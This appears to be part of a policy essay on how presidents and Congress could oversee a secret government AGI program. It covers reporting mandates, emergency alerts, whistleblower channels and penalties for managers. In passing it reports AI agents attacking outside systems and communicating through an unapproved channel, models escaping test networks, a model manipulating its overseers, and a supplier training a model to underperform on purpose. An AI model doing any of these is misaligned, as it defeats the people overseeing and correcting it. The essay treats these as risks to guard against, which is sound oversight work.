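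In Khan and colleagues' debates, one of the two answers was always right and the debaters could find it in the text. The Cold War estimates had neither advantage, and disputes over AGI might also lack both. If the director thinks a model is safe, her critic thinks it is dangerous, and both have bad reasons, even a good debate might show the president which of them argues better and leave him wrong about the model.

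### Persuasion without accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) gives overseers another reason to be careful about one-sided advice. In four experiments, the researchers, from Oxford, AISI and elsewhere, compared how far AI models and skilled humans could change people's minds, using 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people.

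The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policy questions, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners' agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity.

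AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had returned for extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners' sense that someone had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false.

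Each conversation involved a single persuader, so the setup is closer to the lone adviser in Khan and colleagues' experiment than to the debate. The listeners were paid volunteers talking about British policy, and most of the effect faded within months. Senators questioning a program director would presumably be more suspicious. But the fading won't help a president who decides to connect a model on the same day as a persuasive briefing.

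The study suggests simple rules for a hearing. Overseers could give both sides the same number of words and the same time to reply, so that neither could win by saying more. They could also pick ten factual claims at random from each side and have an outsider check them. If a fifth of one side's claims were false, the check would have about an 89 percent chance of catching at least one.

### An AI adviser for the overseers

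Overseers will probably use AI, if only because there will be too much to read. No committee could read OpenAI's 54,218 reruns, and OpenAI had a machine grade them. METR's investigators also relied on AI to review the Hugging Face transcripts, although they considered it unreliable.

An AI assistant is most useful to a layman when she can check its answers. A senator can't check its verdict on whether the containment tests were adequate, but if she asks what the tests left out, it might point out that none of them gave the model more than an hour or let it talk to a technician. She can ask the managers whether that is true and have the red team run the missing tests. Some of the suggestions will be foolish, and managers will have to spend time explaining why, but that does less harm than a wrong verdict she takes on trust.

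An assistant from the program under review would be much harder to trust. The managers would control which version the senator used, what it had learned about the program and how it answered criticism. Even without deliberate rigging, engineers who believed their tests were sound might train a model on documents that said so, and it would fluently repeat their reasoning to her. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a sufficiently powerful model might manipulate its overseers even before its training was complete. If she asked such a model about its own safety, she would be relying on a single adviser that was also the most persuasive one available.

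Overseers could have a rival company's model review reports on the program. Several companies already have models on the Pentagon's classified networks, though some of those companies might also be the program's contractors. Staff could test these models as they would test inspectors, by giving them a mix of sound reports and reports with planted faults. They could also have two companies' models criticize each other's answers, but this would help less if both models had learned the same mistakes from similar data.

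A secret program that succeeded would have a better model than anyone outside it, so its overseers would be using a weaker AI system to question a stronger one. That arrangement did poorly in Engels and colleagues' calculations. The weaker system could still compare dates, notice missing tests and suggest experiments for the red team, if managers had handed over the records it needed.

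## Do reporting mandates close the gap?

Managers who would rather keep their records to themselves may hand them over if a law requires it. Congress likes such laws because it can order a report with one sentence in a bill and leave the work to the managers, whereas inspectors have to travel and red teams need time and computers. Mandatory reports let the people under review write what the reviewer reads, unlike Feaver's other police patrols, such as audits and inspections.

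Judging by the models of strategic advice, overseers will probably learn little from a director's opinion of the risk. But a written report, unlike a friendly briefing, still gives them a dated claim that someone can check. Once the director has signed a statement that engineers ran all 200 safety tests, an inspector can compare it with the data center's logs, and a later president can hold her to it.

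### What the law already requires

Several standing laws could apply to a classified AGI program.

| Subject | When officials must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities | Continuously, including before significant new activities | The House and Senate intelligence committees |
| Special access programs | Every year, and 30 days before a new program starts | The armed services and appropriations committees |
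| Special access programs under a waiver | When the defense secretary decides that the usual report would harm national security | The chair and senior minority member of each of those four committees |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | Within 48 hours after the operation | The defense committees |

The intelligence law requires the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", the same words Congress used for atomic energy in 1946. But the law covers intelligence activities, and the Pentagon could argue that building an AI system is weapons research. The committees might then hear nothing until a spy agency began using the system.

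The law on special access programs, section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, fits better. For each program, the annual report must briefly describe the work and give its milestones, past costs and expected costs. A senator could understand all of that without a technical adviser. But the law does not require the report to include the results of containment tests or an estimate of the danger, so a program that had met its milestones by skipping tests would appear to be going well.

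Under a waiver, only eight members of Congress would receive even that much. They could not easily consult an outside expert, because the department decides who else may know the program exists. The secretary can also waive the 30-day wait, so the eight might learn of the program only after it had begun.

The 48-hour rule, in section 395 of the same title, covers cyber operations by the armed forces that are intended to have effects abroad. If a model escaped from its test environment and attacked a foreign hospital, managers could reasonably say nobody had intended an operation. The rule might therefore not cover the most alarming cyberattack the program could cause.

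### What Congress has added for AI

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes no AI provision that would make the Pentagon tell Congress it had started building AGI. The act does require the Pentagon to write a security policy for all the AI it uses and to set up a team to draft common standards for testing AI models. It also creates a steering committee on advanced AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported before the bill passed that the committee would study whether commanders can override AI systems and whether rivals are pursuing AGI, among other things.

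Another provision bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams before sending Congress a certification. This kind of duty is harder to neglect than an annual report because the department cannot lawfully act until it has reported.

The drafts for fiscal 2027 go further. In May 2026 a subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed a program for reporting AI incidents anywhere in the department, including during development and testing. Its definition of an incident covers near misses, in which a system behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. That would catch a model that got out of its test network and did no damage, provided that somebody noticed. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a central repository for incident reports. Congress was still negotiating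 the final act in late November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would require companies to disclose information about their AI models and report incidents. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). It would cover companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million and that either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists what they would have to disclose, including who can access their model weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards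 or acted without instructions. They would have to recertify this information every 90 days, report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and report other worrying behavior within seven days of finding that it was material.

The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes before then, either on its own or as part of the defense act. Fox reports that Banks has described similar language as part of that act.

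The companies would report to the Pentagon, so in an AGI program most of this information would go no further than the program's managers. Congress would hear only about acute risks, up to seven days after the secretary did.

The 2026 incidents show that such deadlines can speed up reporting only when staff know they have something to report. OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the agents' message board was serious when they found it on June 27, so no reporting period would have begun. On July 20, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, two days after the company told the public. But OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, so a seven-day rule could have produced a report by August 19, about three weeks before the company wrote to Australia.

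### What the NSA told its court

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, spent years reporting to judges who could not check its reports. The judges sat on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to rule on surveillance requests. In 2006 the court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. Analysts could search them only with phone numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism, and the agency had to report to the court on how it handled the data.

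Those reports described an "alert list" of phone numbers that the NSA's computers compared with each day's new records. The agency assured the court that every number on the list had met the court's standard. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about one in nine, had met it.

Justice Department lawyers discovered the error that month, after a briefing at the NSA prompted them to ask more questions. In March, Judge Reggie Walton found that the government had repeatedly described the list inaccurately to the court. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, had explained in a sworn statement that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. An agency lawyer had drafted the description in 2006 and asked colleagues to check it, but nobody had corrected it.

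NSA officials claimed they had believed that the court's standard applied only to records already in the archive. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". Even with the filings and sworn statements, he could not be sure how much of the failure was due to ignorance rather than convenience. For the next six months, analysts generally needed the court's approval for each number they wanted to search.

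A second case, in 2011, concerned internet messages that the NSA collected from cables inside the United States. In May, the government told the court that the equipment often collected whole bundles of messages when only one mentioned a target. Some of the others were between Americans inside the country. Judge John Bates had approved the program based on a narrower description. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program.

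After the court questioned the NSA, the agency had analysts manually review a random sample of 50,440 of about 13 million bundles. Bates estimated from the results that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. That October, he ruled that the agency's rules for handling the bundles violated both the law and the Constitution. He approved stricter rules the following month.

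The court's experience partly supports reporting mandates. Without a written description of the alert list, the lawyers would have had less to compare with what the NSA was doing, and the agency could have claimed it had promised nothing. The public also knows mainly about the errors somebody caught, so the two opinions do not show how often the NSA's other reports were accurate. But the duty to report had existed for more than two years before anyone corrected the alert list, and it could not ensure that the NSA's lawyers understood the agency's computers. Walton told the Washington Post in 2013 that the court had to rely on the government's information and could not investigate violations itself. Two years later, Congress provided for the court to call on outside advisers, including experts in communications technology.

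People designed the NSA's system, so a patient engineer could in principle have traced every part of it. Engineers train an AI model rather than write its behavior line by line, so an AGI program's managers could be honestly mistaken about more of what their system does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers notice 70 percent of the serious faults in a model and recognize the importance of 60 percent of those, and that managers report 80 percent of the faults they hear about. Overseers then learn of about 34 percent of all serious faults. A law that made managers report every fault they heard about would raise this to only 42 percent, because managers can't report faults that nobody has noticed or understood. If better testing instead raised the engineers' 70 percent to 95 percent, overseers would learn of about 46 percent, even if managers still hid some faults.

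### Triggers set in advance

A mandate works better if managers don't have to decide what is important enough to report. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the technical teams of a government AGI project report on three occasions: at regular intervals (such as every quarter), each time the "effective compute" behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method, since a better method gets more out of the same chips.

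The number of reports depends heavily on the spacing of the second trigger. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, companies' safety frameworks in 2025 called for new tests each time effective compute grew twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind). If a program increased its effective compute a hundredfold, those rules would produce six, three and two reports respectively. However, effective compute depends partly on how much better the program's methods have become, which only engineers can estimate. Overseers could add a cruder trigger based on chips and electricity, which a layman can count.

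The list of abilities also has to name the tests. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety results, but it did not specify which tests to run. Managers with the same freedom could choose easy tests. Hastings-Woodhouse would also set the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for stopping work. Managers might, for example, have to report a model that escaped in 1 of 100 simulated attempts and stop work on one that escaped in 5.

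Some triggers could be events that require little judgment to identify, such as a model contacting a computer outside its network or agents exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. Such a rule would have required OpenAI's staff to report the message board, whatever they thought of it. Overseers would have to accept some reports about trivial faults, because the rule is useful only if managers can't dismiss an event as trivial.

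A reporting mandate can also require notice too late. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced in June, would require notice to Congress 15 days before the first use of certain high-risk kinds of AI in military operations. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could wait until 48 hours afterward. The bill's definition of use excludes tests and experiments in a controlled environment, so an AGI system that did research inside a laboratory might never trigger the notice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies tell cleared staff and government agencies about a system's abilities, test results and safeguards before their own employees start using it. An AGI program would need this earlier trigger because its most capable models might never leave the laboratory.

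### Records instead of summaries

Gillibrand's bill would give Congress a "summary" of testing. A summary would probably reduce the 40 failed escape tests to one reassuring sentence and omit the one-hour limit and the missing tool. Neither Gillibrand's staff nor the staff of the senator in that example could recover what the managers had left out.

The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models themselves before release, along with information about their training and safety tests (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A secret military program would need a different reviewer, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and might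 be one of the program's customers.

Raw records help only if someone can read them, but nobody has to read them all at once. The program's computers could send a copy of every test log to an archive outside the managers' control, where most would stay unread. When a question came up, overseers could have experts draw a sample, as the NSA's analysts did in 2011, without asking managers to find the files or giving anyone time to change them. The archive would be a tempting target for spies, so it should contain logs and test results but not the model's weights.

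### A channel for emergencies

Quarterly reports would be too slow to help if a model escaped. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings that the US government established in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. According to a 1979 account, any government official could write a message, and an automated system run by the NSA delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic.

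Sending an alert to all its recipients at once would avoid the office-by-office delay that followed OpenAI's email to Services Australia. In an AGI program, the same alert could reach the president, the defense secretary and the senior members of the committees within minutes.

Only the NSA could forward CRITIC messages, which kept mistaken or foolish ones from reaching the president. If an AGI program's director had that power, she could also block a warning about herself. A duty officer outside the program could hold the power instead, with orders to forward any message describing an event on the agreed list. The officer would only need to check whether the event was on the list, and others could judge how dangerous it was.

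### Penalties for false statements

Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly deceive the government about something material, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law can apply to documents that officials are legally required to send to Congress. Lying under oath is a separate crime. But prosecutors have to prove that the official knew the statement was false. That would have been difficult in the alert list case, because the NSA's director could swear that nobody understood the whole system.

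Even officials who knowingly mislead Congress may go unpunished. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly." Wyden knew the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records but could not lawfully contradict him in public. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, who called his answer "clearly erroneous" after Edward Snowden's leaks that June and said he had been thinking of a different program.

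Managers could also protect themselves by leaving their records unread, as in the earlier example. A mandate could reduce this problem by requiring them to certify how they looked as well as what they found. A manager can truthfully sign "We know of no unauthorized internet access" even if nobody has checked. Signing "Two engineers tried to reach the internet from each of our 12 test environments on March 3" would be a lie if nobody had tried, and an inspector could confirm whether they had. Congress took a similar approach to corporate accounts in 2002, when it required chief executives to certify that they had evaluated their companies' internal controls.

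### Warnings from inside

Engineers would probably be the first to know that something had gone wrong, and they could tell overseers what managers had left out of a report.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel in which an engineer could raise a safety concern through a representative, who would argue the case without naming the engineer. The channel would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it. In a small program, the concern itself might identify the engineer, for example if only four people had seen the test result behind it.

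The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971. In July 2021, 23 staff members at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and the Taliban took the city about a month later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had to subpoena the cable before the department let the committee's leaders read it in 2023. Congress could avoid such a dispute in an AGI program by giving itself a right to see every dissent when the engineer files it. Even members who couldn't evaluate the complaints could notice a sharp rise in their number, such as from two last year to nine this month.

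An engineer who wanted to report a problem outside the program would have to find someone cleared to hear it. In a program under a waiver, only eight members of Congress might qualify, and she might not know who they were. Telling her own senator could be a crime. The department's inspector general is the more obvious choice, although presidents can dismiss inspectors general and the defense secretary can block some of their audits.

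A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. Its definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, which is how managers could describe a dispute over how much testing is enough. Officials can also block a complaint. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the definition. The committees received it about six weeks after the whistleblower filed it, following a public dispute. If a complaint about a secret AGI program were withheld, people outside the program might not know there was anything to dispute.

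Contractors' protection from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing depends on which agency they work for. Under one law, most employees of Pentagon contractors can report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, and can eventually sue if their employer punishes them. That law doesn't cover contractors for the intelligence agencies. A separate law has protected them since 2018, but they have to rely on the executive branch to enforce it. If the NSA ran part of the AGI program, contractors working on the same program could have different rights.

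The law for Pentagon contractors protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, as well as reports of lawbreaking and gross mismanagement. An engineer who thought there was a 5 percent chance that a model would escape might be unable to show that the danger was specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would protect some people who turned out to be wrong, which an overseer has to accept to get early warnings.

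Managers could also take away an engineer's security clearance, which she needs to work on the program. The law forbids them to do this in retaliation. But in 1988 the Supreme Court sharply limited outside review of clearance decisions, and she would have to appeal mostly to officials in the same executive branch. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the GAO to study the Pentagon's whistleblower protections and its use of nondisclosure agreements.

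### Too much to read

Congress already orders more reports than its members could read. In 2014, the Washington Post counted more than 4,000 that federal bodies were due to send Congress that year. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed briefings or reports on subjects from artillery rounds to anthrax countermeasures. Its summary of the bill lists a report on Cuba's military and intelligence activities twice. The House draft would add reports every six months through 2032 on one update to the Pentagon's policies for autonomous weapons and other military AI.

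Field (2026) points out in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate bill also restricts some officials' travel until they meet certain requirements. If a penalty like that were tied to a report, an official would have a good reason to send something by the deadline but less reason to make it informative, because the restriction would end as soon as the report arrived.

Harsher penalties for failing to report can make reports less useful. Banks must report suspicious transactions and can face large fines if they miss one. In a 2011 model by the economist Előd Takáts, banks respond to very high fines by reporting almost everything, and investigators can no longer pick out the serious cases. Managers of an AGI program who feared punishment for any omission could likewise report every server fault and failed login to overseers, who could not then accuse them of hiding anything.

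Overload also weakens deterrence. Suppose overseers' technical staff can check 25 reports a year against the logs, detect 80 percent of the false ones they check, and never accuse an honest manager. If the program sends 100 reports a year, a false one has a 20 percent chance of discovery. With the stakes used earlier (a penalty of 100 and a 0.5 chance of punishment), the deterrent effect is 10, just enough to stop managers who would gain 10 by lying. If Congress orders 400 reports without adding staff, the chance of discovery falls to 5 percent and the deterrent effect to 2.5, so the same managers would lie.

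Overseers could respond by hiring more staff or ordering fewer reports. They could also give every mandate an expiry date, as Congress did in 1995 when it scheduled many old reporting requirements to end. Each report could open with the same few figures on one page, such as tests ordered and completed, safety deadlines missed and dissents filed, so that even readers without technical training could spot a change from last quarter. The staff could then check a random selection of reports without telling the managers which ones.

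## Can civilians punish managers they cannot easily replace?

A random check may prove that the managers knew a report was false. They could still feel safe from punishment, because nobody else understands the program well enough to take it over.

Feaver would not assume that civilians can punish the military, since an army can respond with a coup. Civilians could punish an AGI program's managers without fear of a revolt, but the managers would still have some protection because punishing them might set the program back a year.

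Baker sets out Feaver's five kinds of punishment in *Agency Theory*, and most of them could be adapted to an AGI program:

| Punishment | For military officers | In an AGI program | Cost to the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | More audits and inspections | Daily checks of test logs | Inspectors' time, and some delay |
| Cuts in budget or privileges | Less money for the service | Less money or computing power | A slower program |
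| Removal | Dismissal, or retirement at a lower rank | A new director or contractor | Knowledge that a successor needs months to rebuild |
| Military justice | Court-martial, possibly prison | Mostly limited to uniformed managers | Secrets that might come out at a trial |
| Extralegal action | Anything from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges | A rebuke, or loss of access to the president | Less advice from someone who knows the program |

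Baker notes that budget cuts are a fitting punishment for officers who inflate threats to get more money. An AGI director who exaggerated China's progress would be an obvious candidate for such a cut. Overseers who discovered the exaggeration would also have less reason to fear that cutting the budget would lose the race to China.

### Truman, Clinton and their generals

Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951, but Clinton did not punish Colin Powell for helping to defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Powell remained chairman of the Joint Chiefs until his term ended in September 1993. Bessner and Lorber compared these cases in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (2012) because they saw little doubt that both generals had been insubordinate.

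They link punishment to two conditions: the issue has to matter enough to the civilian, and the military has to support the punishment. Truman thought that widening the Korean War could start a much larger one, and the Joint Chiefs agreed that he should remove MacArthur. Clinton, by contrast, had campaigned mainly on the economy, and the chiefs sided with Powell.

Two cases are weak evidence. If both conditions held for Truman and neither held for Clinton, the comparison cannot show whether one alone would have been enough. Bessner and Lorber also drew the conditions from these two cases, so testing them would require other cases. Both quarrels were famous, so they may be unusual.

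The cases also suggest a third condition, having a replacement ready. When Truman removed MacArthur, he gave the job to General Matthew Ridgway, who was already commanding the ground forces in Korea. In 2010 President Obama removed General Stanley McChrystal, his commander in Afghanistan, after a magazine quoted McChrystal's staff mocking civilian officials. Obama named General David Petraeus to succeed him the same day. A first AGI program might have no one ready to replace its manager.

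Needing the support of the manager's colleagues could be an even bigger obstacle to firing the manager. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They had the legal power to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Many employees also had a financial interest in his return, and government engineers would have less money at stake. Even so, before firing an AGI director, a president would want to know how many engineers would also quit.

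### What each punishment would cost

An expert with scarce skills is hard to replace, and dismissal is also a weaker punishment for her because a company may offer her several times her government salary. By contrast, an Army colonel forced to retire at a lower rank loses part of his pension and has few employers who want exactly what he knows. For an AI researcher, the worst part of being fired might be losing access to the most advanced model in the world.

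Overseers could make the program's director easier to remove by preparing for her departure. They could require a deputy who attends every important meeting, and have engineers document how the system works. They could also ask the deputy to run the program for a month each year to test whether she can do the job. The director might resent this and might choose a deputy who would never replace her, so overseers should appoint the deputy themselves.

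If Congress cuts the program's budget, managers decide what to cut. They could drop safety tests first and tell Congress that it had left them no money for testing. The race with China makes any cut harder to defend. If a president believes the United States is six months ahead, a penalty that delays the program by three months gives up half the lead.

Withdrawing computing power is easier to adjust. Overseers could take away a tenth of the program's chips until engineers ran the missing tests. This takes no technical knowledge, but someone outside the program has to control the data center. Overseers would also have to specify which work loses the chips, because safety tests need computers too.

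Stopping the whole program is the hardest threat to believe, since the president presumably started it because he thought the country needed it. Congress could make a stop more likely by changing what happens when nobody acts. It already holds back part of some offices' money until they deliver a report. If it released an AGI program's money only after an outside board had certified the safety tests, a program without that certification would run short of money even if nobody voted to stop it.

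Criminal punishment would be slow and uncertain. Military law covers few civilians, so most civilian managers and contractors would face ordinary courts. A defendant could argue that she needed secret documents for her defense, and prosecutors might drop the case to avoid disclosing them. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 helps judges handle such evidence, but prosecutors would still have to prove what she had known.

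### Severe threats that nobody believes

Reluctance to punish can undo very good monitoring. In the running example, with competent inspectors and technical staff to check their accusations, the deterrent effect was 22.5, while the gain from shirking was 10. That assumed a 0.5 chance that overseers would punish a manager they had good reason to suspect. If the director is so valuable that the chance falls to 0.2, the effect drops to 9, which is less than the gain from shirking, so the managers shirk.

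A milder penalty can work better if civilians are willing to use it:

| Penalty | Size | Chance that overseers use it | Deterrent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of a replaceable director | 100 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| Dismissal of an indispensable director | 100 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Loss of a bonus and some computing power | 30 | 0.9 | About 12 |

The numbers are invented, and 30 might be too high for the last penalty. But the director can probably guess how much the president needs her, so a president who knows he will not fire her should rely instead on a penalty he would carry out.

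### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Civilians could also punish contractors. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a government penalizes an AI supplier it still needs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the facts.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told the company to remove every restriction on Claude's use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

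On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, though it was to keep serving his own department during the transition. On March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two lawsuits.

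| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery.

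The appeals court thought it was enough that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. It relied partly on an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin had looked at a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed it. The appeals court did not dispute her view of the company's motives, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat.

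The label under the second law therefore remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. On November 20 Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

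The Pentagon could not do without Claude immediately. On March 5 it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

That dependence also weakened the government's case. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here". In April, officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. Judge Lin thought nobody would treat a suspected saboteur this way. Overseers who penalize an AGI contractor while trying to keep it could face the same argument in court.

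Competition made the penalty possible. By May the department had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems. But if one company had built most of a secret AGI program, its rivals might need a year to understand the work. Overseers could pay a second company to keep up with the work and require the first to hand over its code and model weights. This would be expensive, and a second copy of the weights would give spies another target. The engineers would also still work for the first company.

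Losing a government contract may not deter a large supplier. Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most 0.01 percent of that. The bigger threat was losing other customers. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But penalties of this kind also hurt other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption.

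The case is a poor example of shirking, because Anthropic said openly what it would not do and was bargaining over the terms of future work. The department can reasonably answer that elected civilians, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, which was probably the least disruptive and safest penalty available.

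Punishing an open refusal may also lead other suppliers to hide their objections. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A company with the same worries could say nothing and train its model to do certain tasks badly. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, but a subtle weakness would be much harder to find than a clause in a contract.

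### Punishing bad news

The same thing can happen inside a program. Overseers who cannot judge the work depend on managers to tell them about faults. If overseers punish every fault that managers report, managers will soon report fewer.

Suppose engineers find by accident that a model has been reaching the internet, and nobody outside the program knows. If managers hide this, inspectors have a 0.1 chance of discovering it, and overseers then have a 0.5 chance of imposing the penalty of 100, so the managers' expected penalty is 5. If managers report it, and overseers punish reported faults as often and as harshly as discovered ones, the expected penalty is 50. Managers will report the fault only if the expected penalty for reporting is below 5.

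The usual answer is to protect people who report promptly and punish those who conceal. Aviation has tried this for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early while approaching Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

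The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but many pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

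The clearest evidence that protection changes what people report comes from Denmark. In 2001 it passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents but protected them from punishment for what they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by an international aviation safety network, says that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase suggests that the authorities had been hearing about only a small share of incidents, although some of the new reports were probably trivial and the figures don't prove that flying became safer.

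Inspections give people more reason to seek the protection that comes with reporting. The researcher Michal Tamuz found in the 1980s that pilots sent NASA more reports after the FAA began using computers to detect planes that flew too close together. In the AGI example, raising the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the expected loss from hiding the fault from 5 to 25. Managers would then report the fault even if doing so brought them a moderate loss.

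Shielding people from punishment when they report their own violations is safer with pilots than it would be with AGI managers. A pilot usually knows when she has flown at the wrong altitude, and she could die if nobody fixes the problem. Aviation regulators also understand flying well enough to recognize most deliberate violations. A civilian overseer might not be able to tell whether managers had skipped a test by mistake or on purpose, so managers could skip it to meet a deadline, then confess to avoid punishment.

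Overseers can reduce the incentive to skip tests by requiring anyone who reports a skipped test to run it before the program goes on, and by not counting the deadline as met. Skipping a test to save time would then no longer work, and a manager who had skipped one in good faith would lose some time but keep her job.

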